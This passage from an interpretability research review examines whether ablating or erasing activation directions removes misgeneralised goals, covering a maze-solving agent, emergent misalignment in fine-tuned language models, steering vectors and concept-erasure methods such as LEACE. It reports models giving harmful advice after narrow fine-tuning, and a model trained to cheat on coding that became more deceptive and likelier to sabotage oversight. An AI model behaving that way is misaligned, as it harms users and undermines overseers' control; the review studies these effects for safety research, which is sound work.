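The evidence for the corner is much thinner, since nobody has isolated even one circuit that drives the agent toward it. Having several such circuits also wouldn't be enough to explain why the vector changed nothing. If the vector weakened one of five equal influences, the total should still fall by a fifth. Similarly, setting channel 55 to zero reliably but only slightly reduced cheese-seeking. For there to be no change at all, either the vector missed every active circuit or the remaining circuits made up for the loss (known as self-repair).

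### Deleting "go up"

Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, got the same agent to find cheese more often by deleting part of its activations. To find the part of the network that determines which way the agent goes, he compared activations in two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer stood out. When its activations had a high sum, the path to the cheese usually went up.

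He then selected decision squares in 25 × 25 mazes where the sum was above 30. He used 1,000 mazes with the cheese in its training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. Since the two paths separate at a decision square, "up" leads either to the cheese or to the corner:

| Share of cases (%) | Cheese in training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" leads to the cheese, mouse goes up | 99.5 | 34.7 |
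| "Up" leads to the corner, mouse goes up | 0.2 | 60.4 |
| "Up" leads to the cheese, mouse goes another way | 0 | 4.4 |
| "Up" leads to the corner, mouse goes another way | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the cheese was in its training region, a high sum almost always meant that the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high sum more often meant that the corner was up, but the mouse still went up 95 percent of the time. In both cases, a high sum in the channel seems to make the later layers move the mouse up. Betley cautions that distance may explain some of the contrast, because the decision squares were closer to the cheese and the corner in the first set of mazes. Channel 73 shows nearly the same pattern for "right".

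To test whether the channel causes the moves, Betley set all its activations to zero in 1,000 mazes of size 15 × 15 with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The original agent found the cheese in 40 percent of these mazes and the edited agent in 52 percent. In 15.7 percent of the mazes only the edited agent found the cheese, and in 3.5 percent only the original did.

This shows that the channel affects what the mouse does, but the edit probably removed a tendency to go up rather than a goal. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so when the cheese is at the bottom right it seldom needs to go up. Removing a signal to go up would help in these mazes whatever the signal was for. The same edit could easily make the mouse worse at finding cheese at the top left. It could also do harm in mazes like the training ones, where the channel nearly always indicated the cheese's location correctly. Betley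 reports the results of this edit only for cheese at the bottom right, where the edited mouse still missed it in almost half the mazes.

Channel 121 resembles the direction (1, 1) in the earlier coin and wall example because it combines two signals that coincided in training. By the last convolutional layer, the network seems to have converted both destinations into a signal for which way to move. Zeroing the channel removes that signal whether it comes from the cheese or the corner. To remove only the corner's influence, an edit might have to act earlier, before the two combine, or use other channels that keep them separate.

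Betley also set 16 important channels to zero at once in one of his original mazes. The mouse's moves changed a lot, but it still headed for the cheese rather than the corner. He concludes only that the information is spread over many channels. The test is weak because zero is an unnatural value for some channels, such as channel 7, which normally ranges from about 20 to 55. Replacing each channel with its average value, or with its activations from another maze, would disturb the network less.

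From these results, Betley proposes that many components each push for a particular move and that the last layers add up the pushes. The mouse goes to the cheese if

total push towards the cheese > total push towards the corner

This is close to shard theory's picture of competing circuits, and it would explain why the edit to channel 121 helped in some mazes but not in others. But the same rule would hold if the push towards the corner were a constant habit, so Betley's results fit both explanations. He guesses that the agent first learned to go to the top right and only later started learning about the cheese. Once it got the cheese every time, training would no longer have weakened the older tendency. Brown and Young's agents likewise kept preferences from an earlier stage of training.

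### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the failed subtraction. Turner repeated the cheese vector test on the other networks from the same collection, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The vector worked on all of those that ever went out of their way for cheese, though less cleanly on some. He doesn't report the same check for the top-right vector. Wei planned a similar test with a key instead of cheese in a student presentation, *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but still listed the replication as future work. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a new version of the maze task to study how to prevent the problem in training, but doesn't repeat the edits.

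An easy test would be to subtract the top-right vector in mazes that already have a path to the extreme top right. If the vector represents that path, subtracting it should weaken the pull of the corner in these mazes, just as subtracting the cheese vector works when the maze contains cheese. In the formula above, z would fall from 1 to −1 and the pull would drop from b + 1 to b. This would explain the asymmetry, but b would still need an explanation.

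Finding out what b is would take a larger experiment. Researchers could collect decision squares where the mouse chose the corner and others where it chose the cheese, matched for the three distances and for the moves each choice required. They could then look for several directions in the middle layer that predict the choice, and ablate them individually and together in new mazes. The cheese would have to appear in every part of these mazes, so that researchers would not mistake removing a single move, such as "up", for removing a goal. They would also need to check that the mouse still found cheese in its training region.

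If the top-right vector was just the wrong direction, ablating one of the new directions alone should make the mouse choose the cheese more often. If several circuits push the mouse towards the corner, ablating any one direction should have little effect, but ablating all of them together should have a large one. If the mouse goes to the corner out of habit, the directions that predict its choice would mostly reflect how strongly the network registers the cheese, and ablating them would send the mouse to the corner more often, as subtracting the cheese vector does.

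## When does ablating a direction reduce misgeneralised behaviour in language models?

Subtracting a vector did not weaken the maze agent's wrong goal, but similar edits have worked better in language models. In several experiments, ablating a direction removed between a third and three-quarters of an unwanted behaviour, while ablating a random direction had almost no effect. However, it isn't clear that any of these behaviours was the pursuit of a goal. A direction that works for one model or prompt format also often fails for another.

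### Narrow training, broad harm

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned (trained a little further) on bad examples from one narrow area starts giving harmful answers on other subjects too. For example, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model then suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

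Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that they found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

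Most studies use another language model as a judge. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold stops gibberish from counting as misaligned. But an edit could then lower the misalignment rate just by making the model incoherent, so a control with a random direction is important.

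Like the CoinRun levels, the training data don't separate two possible rules. A set of bad medical advice fits both "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers in general", because it has no examples that fit only the narrower rule, such as a question about money with a sensible answer. The model learns something closer to the broader rule.

### A direction for misaligned answers

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses the same method. The method first averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer, so that long answers don't count more than short ones. It then takes the difference between the mean for the misaligned answers and the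 mean for the aligned ones.

Vectors from models with different training data were similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues used a direction from one fine-tuned version of a model to ablate misaligned behaviour in other versions with the same architecture. If this held generally, engineers could find the direction once and ablate it in any model with the same kind of misalignment.

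The activations come from the answers, though, and misaligned answers contain different words from aligned ones. The direction might therefore reflect that the text is harmful without helping to produce it. Ablation can test this. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, computed a similar difference of means for Qwen2.5 models, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. In a model that they had fine-tuned on overtly harmful advice, ablating the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 percent. Ablating a random direction left the rate near 22 percent. The direction therefore contributes to the behaviour, but about half of the misalignment doesn't depend on it.

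Nadaf avoided the problem of different words by running the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only how the prompt described the speaker. He combined such differences into a small subspace before any harmful fine-tuning.

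Adding this subspace to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than in a version fine-tuned on bad advice. But when Nadaf removed the subspace from the fine-tuned version as it generated answers, misalignment fell by only 36 percent (confidence interval 17 to 52 percent), which would take a rate of 27.7 percent down to about 18 percent. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.

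As in the maze agent, adding had a much larger effect than removing. Nadaf leaves open whether the remaining misalignment reaches the output by other routes or the edit was too weak. Timing also matters, since removing the same subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented the misalignment from forming.

### One direction or several?

The directions converge less when the training data are more varied. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5, on datasets in different formats. Some datasets were ordinary questions and answers, including one in which the assistant merely had odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers also rewrote some of the answers as code without changing the content, so that a favourite kind of music, for example, became the output of a short function.

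| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and odd tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and odd tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

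The two datasets in the first row have little in common except their conversational format, yet they give nearly the same direction. The same medical advice in two formats gives much less similar directions. The earlier convergence may therefore have depended on the datasets looking similar.

Li and colleagues then took the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and ablated it in the one trained on medical advice. This significantly increased misaligned answers, while ablating the medical model's own direction reduced them. Although the two directions are almost at right angles, ablating the first can still have an effect because it removes whatever the medical model's activations contain along that direction. That component must have been suppressing the misalignment.

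Other results also suggest a partly shared representation. Drake and Eberstadt found that ablating a direction from a different training set did not remove a model's misalignment. When they took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining, 2.83 percent of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* found a separate direction for each subject area and concluded that its models had no single "evilness" vector. By contrast, Nadaf found that fine-tuning moved the activations of three models in nearly the same direction, but all three had learned from bad advice in ordinary prose.

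Editing attention heads has produced similar results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) selected five heads in each misaligned model and replaced their contributions with those from the model before fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment more than matched random replacements did. For heads that the models had in common, activations from one model could partly substitute for those from another.

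### A goal, a character or a way of talking?

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, each with its own direction, to look for the cause of the misalignment in GPT-4o. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data and added each one's direction to the original model. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

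The strongest of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm and satire. Subtracting the toxic persona direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers had chosen the features by their effects, so some effect was expected, but the same features also worked in models trained on different data. Subtraction can push a feature below its normal level, so this result doesn't show what ablation would do.

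Adding different features led to different kinds of harm. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas one of the sarcasm features made it state falsehoods. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by adding any single feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up on other models, found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

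This looks more like a change of character than a new goal. It also seems to go beyond tone. Nadaf built a second subspace from differences in style, and its overlap with the persona subspace was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 between persona subspaces from different subject areas.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Their judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.60), but noise in the scores would be more likely to hide the pattern than to create it. If fine-tuning brings out a character,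 it does so mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

None of these tests shows that the models were pursuing an outcome, let alone planning towards a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense. The model gives a single answer to each standard emergent misalignment question, and nothing happens afterwards. Advising someone to rob a bank would also be an ineffective way to pursue harm, because most people would ignore the advice.

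A better test would use situations in which the most harmful response sounds polite and sensible. A model with a harmful goal should give that response, while a model that had only adopted a villain's manner would sound openly villainous. The closest case in Wang and colleagues' work is a model they trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored zero on their misalignment questions but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Ablating the feature in such a model and checking whether the sabotage stopped would tell us more about goals than checking whether ablation makes an openly villainous model sound nicer.

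It is also unclear how much the fine-tuning changes the model. Wang and colleagues almost completely realigned a model with 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that the fine-tuning had only amplified something already present. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports very fast realignment at first, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths matched, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

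Emergent misalignment is easier to target with ablation than most learned goals would be. Researchers can compare the same model before and after a short period of training, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, they already know which misbehaviour to look for. The CoinRun agent doesn't allow a similar before-and-after comparison, because nobody has a copy from after it learned to play but before it learned to run right.

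### Asking instead of answering

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) provides a cleaner test of ablation, using a behaviour other than misalignment. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was given 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its trained values, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model "derailed" on 42 of them, meaning it asked for clarification instead of answering.

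A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted derailments with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, before the model had written anything. Some of this accuracy came from the prompts themselves, because ambiguous requests invite questions. To measure how much, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama model that had not produced these responses, and that probe reached 0.72. This serves the same purpose as the raw-observation baseline in Craftax. The gap suggests that the large model's activations contain information beyond the ambiguity of the request.

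He then computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 40 from half of the requests and tested it on the other half. The derailment rate was 40 percent with no edit. Subtracting the direction with increasing strength lowered the rate steadily to 0 percent, and adding it raised the rate steadily to 86 percent. The strongest edits were about as long as the activation vector.

For the ablation, he removed the direction at all 80 layers, so that no later layer could write it back in. He did this twice, swapping the halves. The table shows the number of derailments in 50 requests:

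| Requests tested | No edit | Fitted direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Other half | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The random edit changed the wording of most responses, so it was large enough to affect the output. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so they are unlikely to be flukes of the 50 examples in each half. A second method, ridge regression, gave directions that separated the responses about as well, but their cosine with the first method's directions was only 0.29. Separating the responses well was therefore not enough to identify the right direction.

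Asking a question before writing something cheerful to a mourner is arguably good behaviour, but the experiment shows that one direction can account for most of a model's choice between two kinds of response. Researchers have also linked a single direction to whether chat models refuse requests.

### Buttons that are not on the page

Agents offer a harder test because their inputs change after every action. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. The prompt listed the possible actions at each step, but 32.6 percent of the 2,071 actions the model chose were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that the page did not have. They found that the model had often committed to a strategy, such as searching,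 that the site did not support.

This is closer to pursuing a goal than giving a villainous answer is, although the goal is the user's and only the means are wrong. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted these hallucinated actions with an AUC of 0.80, meaning it had an 80 percent chance of scoring a random hallucinated action above a random valid one. Steering along a probe's direction just before the model named the page element corrected up to 85 percent of hallucinations but turned 7 percent of valid actions into hallucinations. If those rates applied to all 2,071 actions, hallucinations would fall from about 33 to 10 percent of actions. However, an action that exists on the page may still not help with the task.

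The researchers then changed the list of actions from JSON, a common data format, to numbered lines. The probes became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect, although nothing else had changed, including the probes' training data. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction represented a mix of hallucination and list format. This is the same kind of confound as the coin and the wall, because every training example used JSON and so the data could not separate hallucination from format.

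The researchers had even less success with individual components. The best combination of attention heads and perceptron layers corrected only 8.9 percent of hallucinations. One difficulty is that the model gets the same information from different places. In half of the valid steps, it had already used the chosen element, and it could recover the name from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list.

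### When a good detector is a bad control

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on many behaviours and found that their effects varied greatly from one input to the next. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, report that steering produced the opposite of the intended effect on 3 to 50 percent of inputs in that study, depending on the case. Tan and colleagues also found that some behaviours could not be steered at all, and that vectors often stopped working when the prompts changed. They blamed spurious correlations in the examples used to compute the vectors.

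In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used 36 sets of two-choice questions to look for ways to predict which steering vectors would work on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each vector was the average of the differences between paired activations, and steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. For example, if two pairs give the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each and so describes neither well. Steering also worked better when the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it.

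Torop and colleagues found that vectors that detect a concept well do not always control it well. They studied vectors at the outputs of individual attention heads in three models, for five concepts that included corrigibility and short-sightedness. Some vectors separated the examples very well, but on average across inputs, adding them reliably suppressed the concept and subtracting them promoted it.

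Ablating a direction that detects a behaviour can strengthen that behaviour. Suppose that the behaviour's strength is x − y/2, and that y always equals x on ordinary inputs. When the behaviour is present, x and y are both 4 and its strength is 2. When it is absent, all three are 0. A probe that reads only y detects the behaviour perfectly. But when the behaviour is present, adding 2 to y lowers its strength to 1, and setting y to 0 raises it to 4, because y is subtracted. A similar effect could explain why the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse, although nobody has tested this.

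Torop and colleagues don't explain why real models contain such directions, but they found a way to spot them without generating text. They steer one head and check how later heads that also detect the concept respond. If those heads respond as they do when the concept is absent, the vector is probably inverted and its sign needs to be flipped. Adding this check to a standard method, which steers the heads that best detect the concept, improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments.

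Features from sparse autoencoders have similar problems. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's feature-steering results in the open model Llama 3.1. Basic steering worked, but it depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues' features held up better across models, perhaps because those models all came from GPT-4o and the researchers had already selected the features for their effect on behaviour.

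### What the successful ablations have in common

In the successful cases, the direction came from the edited model itself or from a close relative, and researchers tested it on the same kind of prompt. Changing the training data or the format often made the edit fail. If ablating a direction stops misbehaviour in a laboratory test, the edit therefore still needs testing on the prompts the model will receive in use.

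The researchers could also compare contrasting behaviour. Llama sometimes asked and sometimes answered, the misaligned models still gave many aligned answers, and Nadaf used two prompts to create a contrast. An objective that never changes, like the CoinRun agent's, doesn't allow this comparison.

Ablation also works best if the activations' component along the direction is close to 0 when the behaviour is absent. Suppose the component averages 6 with the behaviour and 0 without it. Ablation sets it to 0, which is its average when the model behaves well. If the averages are 1 and −5, the direction separates the two cases just as clearly, but ablation covers only a sixth of the distance between them. This could be one reason why subtracting a large multiple of the derailment direction stopped every derailment while ablating it did not.

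The number of layers ablated may matter too. Jalal-Kamali ablated his direction at every layer and removed 57 and 78 percent of derailments in his two tests, while Nadaf edited three layers and removed about a third of the misalignment. The comparison is only suggestive because these were different behaviours in different models. Even with the direction ablated at every layer, five of the 23 derailments in the more successful test survived, so other information in the activations must have been enough to produce them.

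## Why does information survive when its direction is removed?

A layer can hold the same information in more than one place, so deleting one direction may still leave that information available to the rest of the network. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simplest example, a layer with two activations that both equal some property y, so that h = (y, y).

Suppose a probe uses only the first activation. Its direction is (1, 0), and ablating that direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now outputs 0 on every input, but a new probe can read y from the second activation as well as the old one read it from the first.

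Performance collapses if the network's later layers use the first copy of y, and doesn't change if they use the second. Since y is still in the layer in both cases, performance alone doesn't show whether the network needs y. A collapse shows that the network uses the first copy, but not that it's the only one.

### The refit test

Jiang looked for this problem in small networks trained on three tasks. In the parity task, the network receives a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at every position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each symbol is a way of rearranging three objects, and the network outputs the combined rearrangement so far. In the bracket task, it outputs how deeply nested the current position is, up to a depth of ten. Jiang used five types of four-layer network: a transformer and four recurrent designs, including Mamba. Each type was trained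 four times on each task, for a total of 60 networks.

In the refit test, Jiang trained a new probe on the ablated activations. In a transformer that tracked bracket depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. In a Mamba network that tracked parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them. A probe for more than two classes has several directions, such as ten for the eleven possible bracket depths, but a new probe still succeeded after all of them were deleted at once.

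Both halves of the two-activation example appeared in these networks. On the bracket task, ablating one direction cost the transformer close to a third of its accuracy, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. On parity and permutations, Jiang reports losses of at most 4.9 percent. (An appendix gives much larger losses for parity, 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, so the size of the effect is unclear. The refit result doesn't depend on it.)

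Information can also survive because of how the experimenter chose the direction. Researchers often divide each activation by its standard deviation before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale means dividing by the standard deviation again, which gives large weights to activations that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba language model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so ablating it removed almost nothing. Jiang disregards single-direction results unless the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

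The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. In the small Mamba networks trained on brackets, two layers tied for the most accurate probe. Ablation reduced performance by 12 to 14 percent in one of them and not at all in the other.

### Deleting until no probe works

If one deletion isn't enough, an engineer can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection:

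1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses, so that it gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

With h = (y, y), the first round might remove the first activation and the second round the other.

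Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to word vectors, using words that leaned towards "he" or "she". At first, a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 percent. Ten rounds, which removed ten learned directions, reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent. Removing ten directions that people had chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7 percent.

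Erasing a property from a network's activations is a way to test whether the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 activations per token, and measured how well the model could still predict words. The unedited model was right about 94 percent of the time because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

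| Property erased | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a phrase starts here | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, but erasing this information did no harm. The model apparently didn't use it at that point. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than the random deletion, which is good evidence that the model used something in those directions. The last row is much weaker evidence, because deleting 738 of 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything, whichever dimensions they are.

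Even a large gap between the two columns could come from losing information that only correlates with the property. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12-type set of parts of speech. It recovered only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing them had also removed other useful information.

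### Why the choice of direction matters

Iterative nullspace projection can need dozens of rounds partly because it deletes the directions that classifiers happen to use. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove exactly what a deletion has to achieve. No linear probe can improve on a constant guess if and only if the mean activation vector is the same for every value of the property. An equivalent condition is that every activation has zero covariance with the label:

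Cov(h, z) = 0

where z is the label. "Improve" here means achieving a lower loss under any convex loss function, which includes the usual ways of training a linear classifier.

Let d be the difference between the two means of a two-valued property. Ablating a direction u changes this difference to

d − (d·u)u

which is zero only if u is parallel to d. A probe's direction often isn't parallel to d, so ablating it leaves the means apart and a new probe can succeed. Ablating the direction of d itself always makes the means equal. Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that a single projection does not suffice, which is true in general for a classifier's direction but not for a difference of means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such deletion hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative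 nullspace projection, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, satisfies the zero-covariance condition with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

μ is the mean activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from h. For a two-valued property, if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

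r(h) = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)] d

LEACE therefore measures the property along Σ⁻¹d and subtracts along d. Removing gender from a language model similarly required both a reading vector and a writing vector. If μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes ordinary ablation of d. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the same connection for steering meant to erase a concept.

The edits differ in a simple example where y and s are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and h = (s, s + y). The engineer wants to remove y and keep s. A probe can read y perfectly by subtracting the first activation from the second, so its direction is (−1, 1) scaled to length 1. The difference of means is (0, 2).

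| Edit | h after the edit | Best accuracy of a new linear probe for y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (s, s + y) | 100% |
| Ablate the probe's direction | (s + y/2, s + y/2) | 75% |
| Ablate the difference of means | (s, 0) | 50% |
| LEACE | (s, s) | 50% |

Ablating the difference of means removes y but also erases the second copy of s. If the later layers read s from the second activation, performance will fall even if the network never used y. LEACE avoids this damage.

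The removal method can change a study's conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer, while twenty rounds of an older method, iterative nullspace projection, removed 360 and still left a classifier better than guessing. The older method did the most harm at layer 6, which would suggest that part of speech matters most there, but LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11.

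### What erasure cost the networks

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to repeat the ablations more thoroughly, and measured the damage as a share of the accuracy above chance:

relative loss = (a − a′) / (a − c)

a is the network's accuracy before the edit, a′ is its accuracy afterwards and c is the accuracy of guessing. If a network that gets 98 percent of parities right has a relative loss of 0.71, its accuracy falls to about 64 percent.

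The table shows the results for two pretrained language models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. Both have 768 activations per token, and Jiang deleted up to 256 directions. A probe that guesses has an accuracy of 0.50 on parity and 0.09 on bracket depth.

| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | New probe's accuracy after | Relative loss from erasure | Relative loss from random deletion |
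|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Deleting the larger subspace removed most of Mamba's performance on parity, whereas ablating a single direction had lowered it by only 0.02 percent, which made the information look irrelevant. The erasure was still usually incomplete, since new probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. The losses also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

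The parity results are weaker evidence than they look, because Jiang edited the first layer where parity was readable, which was at or near the end of the network. Only a rescaling and a linear output follow the last layer. If no linear probe can recover parity there, the network's own output can hardly use it either, so a large loss is almost inevitable. The loss confirms that the edit removed what the output uses, but it provides little evidence about whether earlier computation depended on it.

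A small transformer trained on brackets gives better evidence, because depth was already readable in its first layer. Deleting 32 directions there caused a relative loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random ones. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 caused a relative loss of 0.59, so the comparison is fairest at a size where random deletions are still nearly harmless. Even then, two deletions of the same number of directions may remove different amounts of variance, and Jiang checked for this only with single directions.

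After Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last layer of one of the small Mamba networks, a new probe for parity scored 0.514, barely above guessing, yet the network still solved the task. Its output depends only on those edited activations, so they must still have contained the parity in some form that the probe missed.

### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Linear erasure makes the mean activation the same whether a property is present or absent, but the activations can still differ in other ways. Suppose an activation is 0 when the property is absent and either −2 or 2, equally often, when it is present. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but the squared activation is 0 when the property is absent and 4 when it is present. In the experiment on word vectors, a small non-linear network recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy after the accuracy of linear classifiers had dropped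 to 49.3 percent.

Later layers are non-linear, so they may be able to use information that remains after the direction is removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, linear probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had apparently converted the remaining information back into a linear form, though some of it could also have come from special tokens that the edit skipped.

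Some erasure methods are non-linear. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, uses the gradients of a non-linear classifier to decide how to move each activation vector. However, Jiang cites research in which protecting against one kind of non-linear classifier did not protect against another. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding the information from every non-linear classifier without ruining the activations is intractable unless you know in detail how the data was generated.

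Even the guarantee against linear probes is limited. Suppose an activation is always 0 when a property is absent, but when the property is present, the activation is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. The means are equal, so logistic regression would not detect the property. Yet if both cases are equally common, the rule "present if below −0.5" is right five times out of six, and a network could easily apply such a threshold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can still rank inputs better than chance when the means are equal.

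The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, not to each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. This would happen if an activation equaled the gender label y for nurses and −y for an equal number of surgeons. Similarly, an eraser fitted on all of an agent's levels could leave the wall's position readable on the distinguishing inputs.

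Further training can exploit the information that remains after a direction is removed. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how much a profession classifier's success rate differed between men and women. The difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the difference rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

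Erasure can also remove too much, because it deletes whatever covaries with the label. SPLINCE, a method discussed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, reduces this problem by preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label the engineer wants to keep. This can't work if the two labels always agree, as the positions of the coin and the wall do in the original CoinRun levels.

### From bracket depth to goals

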